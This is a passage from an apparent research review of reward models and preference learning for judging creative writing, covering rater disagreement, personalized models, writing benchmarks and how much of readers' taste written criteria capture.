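How developers should handle disagreement depends on its source. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that machine-learning researchers have too often treated disagreement as noise to be minimized, when some of it reflects real differences between people. If a dataset has one anonymous vote per pair, developers can't tell noise from stable differences in taste, or from a change in one reader's taste over time.

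*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the repeated judgments needed to separate noise from stable taste. People compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Three days later, ten participants repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally thought one answer much better and 58.6% when they had thought it only slightly better.

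The ceiling formula also applies to one person's choices in two sittings. Repeat agreement of 68% implies that even a scorer that perfectly modeled each person's taste would predict a given choice only about 80% of the time. This figure is rough because the sample was small, and the comparisons weren't about fiction, but the same method could easily be used with stories. If readers of stories were equally consistent, and agreed with each other as little as the lay readers did, modeling each reader's taste could raise the ceiling from about 64% to 80%. The gain would come from stable personal taste, and the remaining 20% would be noise or change.

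Telling noise from a change in taste takes more than one repeat of the same choices. If readers are merely inconsistent, their choices should match the first ones about as often after a year as after a week, provided a week is long enough for them to forget the first sitting. If their tastes are changing, they should agree less with their old choices as time passes, while still agreeing with recent ones.

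Stable differences between readers may also divide them into factions, such as people who like experimental prose and people who can't stand it. Zhu and colleagues looked for factions among their designers by counting Condorcet cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With four designs and five raters choosing at random, about 21% of prompts would contain a cycle. The observed rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0% across nine criteria and were significantly below the random rate for four of them. They conclude that the designers shared a weak common preference with individual noise, and they rule out factions.

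The low rates are evidence against purely random choices, but much weaker evidence against factions. The readers of stories A, B and C form two perfectly consistent factions, yet their majority preferences contain no cycle, because when two factions differ in size, the majority follows the larger one. Cycles require at least three factions or further noise.

A more direct test is whether a person's earlier choices help predict their later ones better than other people's choices alone do. This requires a record of who made each choice and enough choices from each rater. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) takes this approach with fiction. It fits a separate model to each reader, then groups readers whose choices depend on similar features of the text.

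### Predicting a range of scores

Developers who have only anonymous choices can still train a model to show where readers are likely to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each text a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts an average and a spread for each text, and wide spreads make two texts harder to rank with confidence.

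They tested the method on a dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of the variation in scores that the text explains, called r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture, showing that something was missing from the data.

The predicted range can also change which answer ranks higher. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of each range, did so for 13.4%, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

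Pessimism makes sense when an answer might be judged dangerous. For fiction, it would penalize a daring story for dividing readers, even if many of them loved it. A wide range of scores also doesn't show why readers disagree, since random choices and opposed tastes can both produce one.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) allow the range of scores to take any shape, including one with several peaks. Their model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times for the same text gives 32 scores, which may cluster around one value or several.

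In a dataset where several people rated the same chatbot answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5% of answers and formed separate clusters for 28.2%. In another dataset, raters took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs when judging overall quality, but agreed completely on 87.1% of examples when judging harmlessness. With only a few ratings per answer, some clusters will appear by chance, so these figures probably overstate how often raters split into camps. Still, the higher agreement on harmlessness suggests that how much raters disagree depends on what they are judging.

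The model's predictions partly followed the human pattern. It predicted several peaks for 63.2% of the answers that drew both high and low helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of those on which raters differed by at most one point. A prediction of several peaks is therefore only a modest sign that people disagree. For helpfulness, the model's predicted ratings were closer to the human ones than those of a baseline that assigned the same overall distribution to every answer. For correctness, the baseline did slightly better on two of three measures.

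When Wang and colleagues let the model skip the 30% of helpfulness comparisons it was least sure about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%, but penalizing uncertain answers without skipping any improved results by less than half a point. The model averaged 66.2% across standard benchmarks. A comparable single-score model averaged 62.3%, and one trained on far more data reached 76.9%. None of these tests used fiction.

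### A model for each reader

If disagreement comes from stable taste, a developer can include the reader's identity or past choices in the model's input. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected such choices from 60 people, who each judged 100 pairs of 150-word excerpts from old and modern fiction, poetry, Reddit stories and some AI writing. Models trained on 90 choices from one reader predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. With 15 choices, accuracy was around 70%.

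A model trained on majority votes reached 67.7%, but it was predicting the majority's choices, so the gap between 67.7% and 75.8% doesn't measure the gain from personalization. Still, 75.8% is well above what a model that ignored who was reading could achieve if these readers agreed as little as the lay judges of the AI imitations. Adding participants' answers to a survey about their reading habits and tastes didn't reliably improve on a model trained on their choices alone. Asking new users which genres they like is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they choose.

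*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) made the more direct comparison, though with app screens instead of stories. Twenty professional designers judged the same 600 pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.248. A separate model for each designer predicted that designer's choices with 60.2% accuracy, while a pooled model trained on 20 times as much data was 57.5% accurate. The gain supports the idea of stable personal taste, but it is small. The ceiling for a kappa of 0.248 is about 75%, so the pooled model's main problem was that it missed most of what the designers had in common, rather than that they disagreed.

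The main difficulty is getting enough data from each person. Peng and colleagues' designers each spent about 90 minutes on their 600 choices, and ordinary users provide far fewer. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) draws on two datasets of real users, in which the median person supplied 7 and 22 preference pairs respectively, even after the researchers removed anyone with fewer than five.

Newer methods try to learn a user's taste from fewer choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized generative reward model whose accuracy on chatbot answers rose from 59.8% with one known choice per user to 72.7% with three, then leveled off. Grouping users into 50 prototypes, which let the model use data from similar people, raised accuracy to 74.3%. Grouping is a compromise between a pooled model and a fully personal one, and it works only to the extent that tastes cluster.

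Results from simulated users deserve more caution. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalized reward models on three datasets of simulated users. In two of them, each user always picks the answer rated higher on one quality, such as honesty. In the third, each user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. Such users never get tired or change their minds, so a method may do much better with them than with people.

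### Asking for reasons

A choice contains little information, so it is natural to ask raters to explain it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through conversation. A participant judges a few examples of an AI agent's behavior and explains each judgment. The language model GPT-3.5 then guesses which features the person cares about and suggests others they may have overlooked. After the person replies, the model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on their behalf.

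In the first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behavior in a simple game about picking apples. Accuracy was 68% with the conversation and 59% with a version that collected explanations but had no discussion. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, though this result is less certain because the sample was small.

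The studies also compared small neural networks trained on pooled and individual labels. For respect, where kappa was 0.336, the pooled network did no better than chance, while individual ones reached 59%. For the driving dilemmas, where kappa was 0.460, the pooled networks reached 77%, and individual ones reached 79% or 67% depending on the type of network. Blair and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much people's values differed. That is probably partly right, but a kappa of 0.336 still leaves a good deal of shared judgment to learn, so the network or its training data must also have contributed to the pooled network's failure.

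People's explanations of their choices can show what they disagree about. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Their explanations included recurring trade-offs, such as sparse against dense screens and decorative images against plain layouts. This makes it less likely that the designers chose at random, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because they saw their earlier choices before explaining them and may have made up reasons to fit.

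Explanations are also slow to collect. The designers spent about three hours each on theirs. The conversations about respect averaged 16 minutes and covered only four examples, while participants labeled 50 examples without discussion in under 14 minutes.

The conversation can also change the preference it is meant to record. Several participants revised their idea of respect when they saw an example that didn't fit it, or when the system suggested a feature they hadn't considered. A reader who discusses a daring story with a language model might come to admire the story, or might only adopt the model's way of talking about it. Developers would then have two different judgments from the same person, and they couldn't determine from more data which one the reward model should learn.

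## How accurately reward models predict which writing people prefer

Published accuracy scores for reward models on writing range from below chance to above 80%. Much of this spread comes from the tests, which record different kinds of judgment. LitBench uses Reddit upvotes, while WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset from *Beyond Correctness*, uses trained annotators' grades. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added StoryRMB, where the task is to pick the best of four stories and the labels come partly from language models.

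| Test | Texts to compare | Basis of the label | Guessing | Best general-purpose model | Best model trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Two human stories | Reddit upvotes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Two AI texts | Annotators' grades | 50% | 82% in English, disputed | None tested |
| StoryRMB | Four stories, at least three by AI | Human authorship, or rankings by people or language models | 25% | 66% | 75% |

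These scores belong to models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a dated guide to what current models can do.

### Predicting a forum's votes

Fein and colleagues took LitBench's 2,480 test pairs from stories posted since the start of 2023 and its 43,827 training pairs from older ones. A model could have scored 65% on the original pairs by always picking the longer story, so the researchers removed pairs until longer stories won and lost equally often.

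This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. Fein and colleagues trained the same small reward model on larger but less carefully cleaned sets of pairs. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to when the stories were posted, its accuracy leveled off at 65%. With about a million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, it reached 70% but had a strong tendency to score the longer story higher. LitBench's much smaller training set gave better results than either.

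Training on the forum's votes made reward models much more accurate at predicting them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, agreed with the votes 58% of the time when prompted as a judge. A numerical reward model built on a Llama model of the same size and trained on the votes reached 78%, as did the best generative reward model. Of ten judges not trained on the votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%. With this many pairs, the sampling error is under two points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain the trained models' lead.

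Some of that lead probably comes from learning the forum's tastes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. They also fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the votes with 61% accuracy from 32 features of the stories. Stories tended to do better if they showed the protagonist's inner thoughts and worse if they explained an invented world at length. Twists and jokes are literary merits, but readers of a forum for playful prompts may value them more than most people do. The researchers also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

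The trained model did much worse outside the forum. For each of 40 prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories, then asked crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model ranked first and last. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is a weak result for the best against the worst of 64, even allowing for how little lay readers agree, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in the same study.

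Fein and colleagues also tested the model on five benchmarks that Tuhin Chakrabarty and co-authors built largely from AI-written drafts and edited versions of them. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% and was 52% across all 4,736 pairs, little better than guessing. The 78% accuracy is therefore specific to one community's votes on human-written stories. That figure also measures agreement with many people's combined votes, so the limit on predicting individual readers' choices doesn't apply to it.

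### Finding the best of four stories

StoryRMB contains 1,133 sets of four stories. In 509 of them, one story is by a human author from r/WritingPrompts and three are by AI. Annotators, all students of English, checked that the human story was the best, and the researchers dropped 91 sets where the annotators were unsure.

In the other 624 sets, AI wrote all four stories, and four language models made the initial rankings. When these largely agreed, the annotators checked the result, and the models' ranking stood if an annotator couldn't decide. When the rankings conflicted, people ranked the stories themselves.

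GPT-4o did best among the general-purpose models, identifying the chosen story 66.3% of the time. ArmoRM, the best of the general numerical reward models, scored 49.7%, and another, QRM, scored 14.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so QRM consistently rated stories marked as worse above the chosen ones. This is probably because it gives AI prose higher scores, since Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse when a human wrote the chosen story.

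The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 94,000 pairs of stories to make their own reward model, StoryReward-Qwen. The training raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 75.0%.

Part of that gain may come from recognizing human authorship. About 30,000 of the training pairs match a human story with an AI rewrite and treat the human version as better. StoryReward-Qwen also favored irregular sentence lengths, which are typical of human prose, more strongly than the benchmark's labels did. In an earlier attempt, the researchers trained on unaltered human continuations paired with AI ones, and accuracy on StoryRMB fell below 30%. They suspect that the model had learned to spot surface differences instead of judging the stories.

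The labels for the AI-only sets have a different weakness, because a high score on these sets may mean little more than agreement with other language models. When a language model scored each story, its top choice matched the label in 94% of the AI-only sets, but in only 54% of the sets that included a human story.

A separate experiment avoids both problems. For each of about 100 prompts, people ranked 16 stories written by a single AI model, without starting from a language model's ranking. The researchers then compared StoryReward-Qwen's top pick with those of five other reward models. People had ranked its pick higher for 68% to 75% of the prompts and lower for 14% to 26%, depending on the other model. StoryReward-Qwen had no human prose to recognize, so this is better evidence that it had learned something about what readers like.

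### Checking WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench was meant to pair responses that differed in creativity, style and emotional effect but matched in correctness and length. Two writing instructors outlined prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious errors, and annotators graded the rest.

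On the resulting 1,800 pairs (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese), four numerical reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The generative reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.8% on the English pairs. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that ordinary reward models mostly detect errors, and that a model may need to reason before judging style.

The 81.8% is an outlier. The paper's six results, from three generative reward models each tested in two languages, average about 65%. The two models other than RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored between 50% and 63%.

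A later paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reports a far lower score for the same model, 59.8% on what appear to be the same English pairs. With that figure, the three generative models average about 60% in English, and the best numerical model beats two of them and essentially ties the third.

Neither paper explains the 22-point difference. Text order is unlikely to account for it, since reversing the order changed this model's scores on other benchmarks by at most 12 points. The original results also list a score of 85.9% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English scripts. Other models' scores in that category fit a total of 23 pairs, but no whole number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%.

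The low average for numerical reward models is misleading too. The paper calls it statistically indistinguishable from chance, but one of the four models, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so this model had clearly learned something relevant.

Two of the other English results look like a copying error. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general-purpose one, have the same average and the same scores in seven of eight genres, and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. Unrelated models would almost never match so closely, so at least one row is probably wrong. This weakens the paper's claim that larger numerical reward models do no better than smaller ones, because that claim relies on the Skywork model.

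The models may not all have judged the same pairs, although the paper describes testing every model on the full dataset. The English nonfiction scores are consistent with a total of 104 pairs for most of the reward models and 128 for the LLM judges, so small differences between the two groups are hard to interpret.

The matching for length and correctness was also loose. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long chosen texts account for much of the gap, but a scorer could still do better by favoring length. The grading guidelines allow a score of 1 for text in the wrong language or with awkward word choice, and at least half of the rejected Chinese texts received a 1 or a 0, so some of them may have lost because of basic faults.

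### Large swings in small genres

*Beyond Correctness* emphasizes how unstable the models were across genres. On Chinese poetry, for example, one reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. These scores correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores also fit 11 pairs. A model guessing at random would score at least that far from 50% about 6.5% of the time. With 21 models and several genres this small, a few such scores should occur by chance.

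The paper describes a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, but this can't be right. With 51 categories, the Chinese part would need at least 1,020 pairs, but it has 600.

The gap between LLM judges' scores on two Chinese genres is too large and consistent to be due to chance. On 118 pairs of promotional and communication writing, which includes advertisements and speeches, all 14 judges scored below 50%, with an average of about 38%, so they tended to prefer the texts that the annotators had rejected. On 172 pairs of fiction, all 14 scored above 50%, with an average of about 66%.

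The evidence also supports the finding that general-purpose scorers predict these annotators' grades poorly. The best LLM judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English, and most of the others scored between 46% and 61%.

The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker. In *Beyond Correctness*, LLM judges built to reason at length did no better than other LLM judges. Fein and colleagues found that having a generative reward model write out its reasoning before its verdict lowered its accuracy on LitBench from 78% to 72%.

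### Results from 2026

Newer LLM judges have not done clearly better on WritingPreferenceBench. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several on a sample of its pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B scored 63.9% with reasoning and 61.6% without it. The sample seems to contain only 263 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about six points, which is too large to determine which judge is best.

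Reward models built for writing have made modest progress. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that a generative reward model reached 80.7% agreement, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best numerical reward models. The test is probably LitBench, since the comparison scores match. The gain over the best numerical models is only slightly larger than sampling error.

A generative reward model choosing between two texts will often pick the right one even if its written assessment is poor, and training that rewards correct verdicts then reinforces the poor assessment. To address this in *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 examples with human critiques to teach a second model which points a good assessment should cover. They then rewarded the reward model for covering those points as well as for choosing correctly, which improved accuracy on seven benchmarks,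 including LitBench. Their work also suggests caution about any generative reward model that predicts readers' choices well, since its stated reasons may have little to do with its success.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Do reward models mainly detect errors?

Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a general benchmark that emphasizes safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. But numerical reward models average only 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, where both texts in each pair are supposed to be free of errors. *Beyond Correctness* infers from this gap that the models had mainly learned to detect errors and had learned little about style.

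StoryRMB offers some evidence that models detect errors more reliably than they judge other qualities. Xia and colleagues sorted their sets of stories by the quality that most distinguished the chosen story from the others. Of the five qualities, fluency is probably the closest to an absence of errors. GPT-4o found the chosen story 73% of the time when that quality was fluency and about 64% of the time when it was creativity. ArmoRM scored 56% for fluency and 44% for characterization. There are exceptions, such as InternLM2-20B-Reward, which scored 41% when the main difference was relevance to the prompt and only 17% when it was fluency.

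The contrast between the two benchmarks is weak evidence because they differ in much more than errors. They cover different subjects, their labels come from different people, and people probably agree more about whether an answer is unsafe than about whether a poem is moving. A better test would use the same pairs twice, first unchanged and then with a few mistakes added to the text readers preferred. If reward models' scores didn't reflect the difference in style but changed sharply when the mistakes were added, the explanation would have much stronger support.

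Some evidence also suggests that reward models are unreliable at detecting errors. The 2026 paper that reported 59.8% on writing for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B also tested a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model of the same family on IFBench, where responses must obey explicit instructions such as including a keyword or writing exactly two paragraphs. The model scored 55.2%. If it had mainly learned to catch errors, it should have done much better. Following instructions is only one kind of correctness, though, and the model might be better at detecting bad grammar or unsafe advice.

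LitBench is evidence that numerical reward models can learn more than how to detect errors. A numerical reward model learned to predict 78% of the votes between stories. Fein and colleagues found that some losing stories had grammatical mistakes or were incoherent, but these flaws did not generally explain why stories lost.

A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the models had the wrong training data. On both LitBench and StoryRMB, a small model gained about 20 points from training on relevant pairs. None of the 21 models in *Beyond Correctness* had trained on its annotators' choices, so their scores show how badly general training prepares a model to predict those choices. They don't establish a limit on what reward models can learn.

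Training a reward model on one kind of writing may not help it judge another. WQRM, a reward model based on experts' edits of prose, scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, about chance. The LitBench model did little better than chance on the benchmarks that include such edits. This suggests that forum voters, professional editors and trained annotators apply different standards, and that a model that learns one group's standards won't necessarily learn another's.

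The results for Chinese promotional writing fit this explanation too. A judge that couldn't distinguish styles should score about 50%. The judges averaged 38%, so they were responding to some difference between the texts, but usually chose the one the annotators had rejected. They may have favored ornate or emphatic copy that the annotators found formulaic, but the scores can't show what the difference was.

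The annotators' grades suggest that few pairs were too close to call, since the chosen English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6. However, these averages probably exaggerate the difference. Each prompt had up to 100 responses, and selecting pairs with different grades favors texts that happened to get generous or harsh annotators. A pair could also qualify when one of its three annotators disagreed with the other two. A new panel could judge the same pairs to test how much of the difference is real. If it made the same choice 90% of the time, close calls could not explain accuracy in the 50s.

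Researchers could then train a reward model on some of the annotators' choices and test it on the rest. If accuracy rose to the high 70s, as it did on LitBench, the main problem would have been a lack of training data. If it stayed near 55% while human panels agreed with each other, that would be much better evidence that reward models struggle with style. The existing 1,800 pairs are probably too few for this test, since reaching 78% on LitBench took more than 40,000.

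## How much of taste can be written down as criteria

Collecting tens of thousands of choices from every kind of reader is expensive, so developers often write down what they want instead. They give an LLM judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the dialogue reveals character", and train a language model to score well on it. Some developers use written principles in a similar way to teach models ethical behavior. Reward models that learn from people's choices can also use named criteria. The generative reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, assesses stories for coherence, originality and emotional engagement before choosing between them.

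A rubric can only train a model toward the qualities it lists. If readers also respond to a quality that nobody has managed to list, the training doesn't reward the model for it.

### Programs, criteria and texts

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what written criteria leave out. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from software, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. People had already made these judgments for their own purposes, such as when an editor chose a story for a best-of list, a conference accepted a paper, or a Reddit user upvoted a joke. The researchers turned the judgments into 42 prediction tasks, such as telling jokes with many upvotes from jokes with few.

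For each task, they built models that differ in what they get to see. The program-based model sees only what software can compute from a text, such as how long its paragraphs are or whether a piece of code runs. The criteria model also sees scores from an LLM judge, which reads each text and grades it on one written criterion at a time. For stories, the most useful criteria included "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning". The full model is Llama 3.1 8B trained on the texts themselves. (The researchers also trained a version that saw the criteria scores next to the text, and used whichever version did better.)

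Language models proposed many of the criteria after comparing texts that people had favored with texts they hadn't. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written for rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. The criteria model then learned from past decisions how much weight to give each criterion. Learning the weights makes this a fairly generous test of written criteria, because a developer who writes a rubric by hand has to guess how much rhythm matters compared with suspense.

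### The gap for Reddit stories

The researchers report each model's AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen text that people favored scores higher than a randomly chosen one they didn't. If two favored stories score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.6 and 0.2, the favored story scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that it also compares stories written for different prompts.

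The articulability gap is the part of a group's shared preference that the full model can predict and the criteria model can't:

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(criteria model)

To compare tasks, the researchers also calculate how much of the full model's lead over guessing the criteria model achieves:

articulated share = (AUC(criteria model) − 0.5) / (AUC(full model) − 0.5)

One task uses 96,080 stories from r/WritingPrompts, the forum LitBench draws on, half of which had enough votes to count as popular. On stories held back from training, programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609, the criteria model 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The gap between the criteria model and the full model is 0.127. Measured from the chance AUC of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%.

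The 57% is a share of what one small model could learn about the forum's combined votes, not of taste as a whole. It leaves out personal taste and any shared preference the model failed to learn. Fein and colleagues' trained reward model also predicted the same forum's votes much better than their list of story features did.

### Cues that have little to do with quality

Some of the full model's performance may come from cues that predict votes but don't make a story better. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such cues for the Reddit stories and subtracted the part of the full model's score that the cues could predict. This lowered its AUC to about 0.73, which makes the articulated share 0.165 / 0.23, or about 72%.

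Whether 57% or 72% is nearer the truth depends partly on what counts as taste. The strongest cues on the list were choppy paragraphs, blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. A language model made the final decision about which cues were irrelevant to quality, and the researchers acknowledge that no statistic can settle this. Someone who enjoys choppy paragraphs could fairly object that this is a preference about style. The subtraction also affected only the full model, although the criteria model may benefit from some of the same cues. Adding the full model's score to a criteria model that already had all 70 cues still raised the AUC by almost 0.10.

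Posting time is a more serious problem. Unlike LitBench, the new dataset doesn't control for the advantage of posting early. Posting time and order alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.829, higher than that of the model given the stories. Adding time and order to the list of cues cut the full model's extra contribution from 0.097 to 0.037.

That correction may be too strong, because enthusiastic regulars might both post early and write what the forum likes. Removing the effect of timing would then also remove some real preference. When the researchers instead compared stories from the same fifth of the posting order, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.089, about 30% smaller than before. The gap for these stories seems real, but its size is quite uncertain.

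### Could better criteria or better judges close the gap?

The researchers kept searching for criteria until new ones stopped helping. To estimate the value of those they had missed, they adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to known species, few species probably remain undiscovered. In the last round of the search on Reddit stories, 36.7% of the proposed criteria were new, and the whole search had raised the AUC by 0.015. The estimate for the missing criteria is then:

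0.015 × 0.367 / (1 − 0.367) ≈ 0.009

This puts the ceiling for written criteria at an AUC of 0.674. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, and its estimate here was too low. When the researchers added criteria found by other published methods, the AUC rose to 0.703. One of those methods, ExperiGen, reached 0.689 without any of the original criteria. The outside criteria added more than the formula allowed in ten of the 13 tasks where a comparison was possible.

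The paper's revised ceiling for Reddit stories is 0.712, which is still below the full model's 0.792. The main text nevertheless bases its 57% on the original 0.665. The articulated share varies a good deal with the figures used:

| AUC of criteria | AUC of full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.665 (original) | 0.792 (unadjusted) | 57% |
| 0.665 (original) | 0.73 (cues removed) | 72% |
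| 0.712 (revised ceiling) | 0.792 (unadjusted) | 73% |
| 0.712 (revised ceiling) | 0.73 (cues removed) | 92% |

The last figure is probably too high, because it combines the most favorable estimate for the criteria with a full model that has lost some legitimate information. Still, a developer who reads only the 57% figure would underestimate what a thorough rubric can do.

A weak judge could also make good criteria look bad. The researchers tried five judges on the story task with the same criteria, and the AUC ranged from 0.619 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.660 with Gemma-4-31B. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge made little difference for stories. More capable judges did better, and all five were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 might narrow the gap further. Closing it completely would require an improvement over Gemma about three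 times as large as Gemma's improvement over Llama.

The researchers also asked a judge to predict whether each text would succeed, without giving it any criteria. For stories, its predictions were worse than those based on the criteria, with an AUC of 0.607. For academic papers, where success meant being heavily cited, its AUC was 0.835, far above the criteria model's 0.724. The judge may have memorized some famous papers. If it didn't, breaking its judgment down into separate criteria lost much of the information behind its predictions.

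### Describing a story is easier than stating the standard

A further experiment suggests that subtle qualities of the prose, such as the sound of a sentence, are only a small part of what criteria miss. A language model described each Reddit story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions alone. With all the training data, this model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories. The descriptions preserved 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria.

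Praise hidden in the descriptions doesn't seem to explain this. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers had the descriptions rewritten as plot summaries with all evaluative language removed, and the AUC barely changed (from 0.746 to 0.741). When they read 40 of the original descriptions, they found a comic twist or subversion in 41% of those for popular stories and 31% of the rest.

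So most of what the criteria missed can be put into words, at least in a description of a particular story. But nobody managed to write down a general standard for deciding which stories readers would like. A person can say that a story is about a necromancer who raises a murdered child, and readers may reliably enjoy that story, even though no rule in the rubric predicts it. The remaining 23% depended on the story's own text, and some of that may well be prose style.

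Some standards are easy to state but hard to apply. When two annotators read texts that the full model had judged correctly and the criteria model had not, they often pointed to novelty or an unexpected turn. "Avoid overused jokes" is a clear instruction, but an LLM judge given a similar criterion marked 99% of jokes as cheap or overused. It read one joke at a time, so it had nothing to compare each joke with. An editor who has read thousands of submissions can apply the same instruction much better.

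The researchers tested this idea by telling the criteria model how people had received the most similar texts in the training data. This closed 46% of the gap for academic citations but only 12% for Reddit stories, and it did nothing for jokes. Their measure of similarity relied on shared words, so it would have missed the similarity between two stories that told the same plot in different words.

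### Editors, jokes and crowds

Expert-selected fiction showed no articulability gap. The models had to predict which very short stories a guest editor would choose for the annual Wigleaf Top 50 from a longlist that another editor had already approved. The criteria model reached an AUC of 0.605 and the full model 0.593.

This result is poor evidence that a rubric could replace an editor. Neither model could predict the choices well, and a gap can't appear between them if the full model has learned almost nothing. The full model had only 1,568 stories to learn from, all of them good enough for the longlist. The lack of a gap could still mean that editors' taste is easier to state than a crowd's, perhaps because editors have to defend their choices.

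Academic papers allow a cleaner comparison, because the researchers could study different decisions using the same kind of text, the abstract. Criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for papers that won special recognition, 61% for papers accepted by a conference and 58% for papers later cited often. The order is the same, with expert selection the easiest to write down as criteria, but the differences are small.

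Criteria worked surprisingly well for humor. On the Reddit forum r/Jokes, they reached 0.721 and the full model reached 0.760, so the articulated share was 0.221 / 0.260, or 85%. The best criteria described how a joke works, such as whether it misleads the listener before a reveal. Programs did much worse, probably because they can't easily detect misdirection. Length may explain part of the contrast with fiction. The jokes had about 30 words or fewer, and among tasks based on crowd votes, longer texts tended to have larger gaps.

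Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to be larger when more people's judgments went into each outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and newcomers learn by taking part. A large community might well develop preferences that none of its members could fully explain.

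The correlation only weakly supports this idea, as the paper's appendix makes fairly clear. The number of judges mostly reflects the type of decision, since one person accepts an answer to a question, a few reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd votes on stories. These decisions also differ in many other ways. Properties of the deciding process, including the number of judges, accounted for only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

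Some apparent gaps come from combining communities that have different standards. The researchers tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four forums about fiction, including r/books and the horror forum r/nosleep. With all four combined, the criteria model had an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted the criteria separately to each forum, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Each forum's rules were fairly easy to state, but no single weighting of the criteria worked for all of them. For votes on Reddit stories, fitting a separate model to each genre did not narrow the gap.

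### Using criteria to choose between stories

The gap matters in practice if the two models choose different texts. For stories written by people, the researchers could compare those choices with the forum's votes. They took prompts that had received both popular and unpopular stories and had each model choose one story. The full model chose a popular story 6.1 percentage points more often than the criteria model (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.7). When the models disagreed, the full model was right roughly 1.5 times as often as the criteria model. Posting time could account for some of this advantage too.

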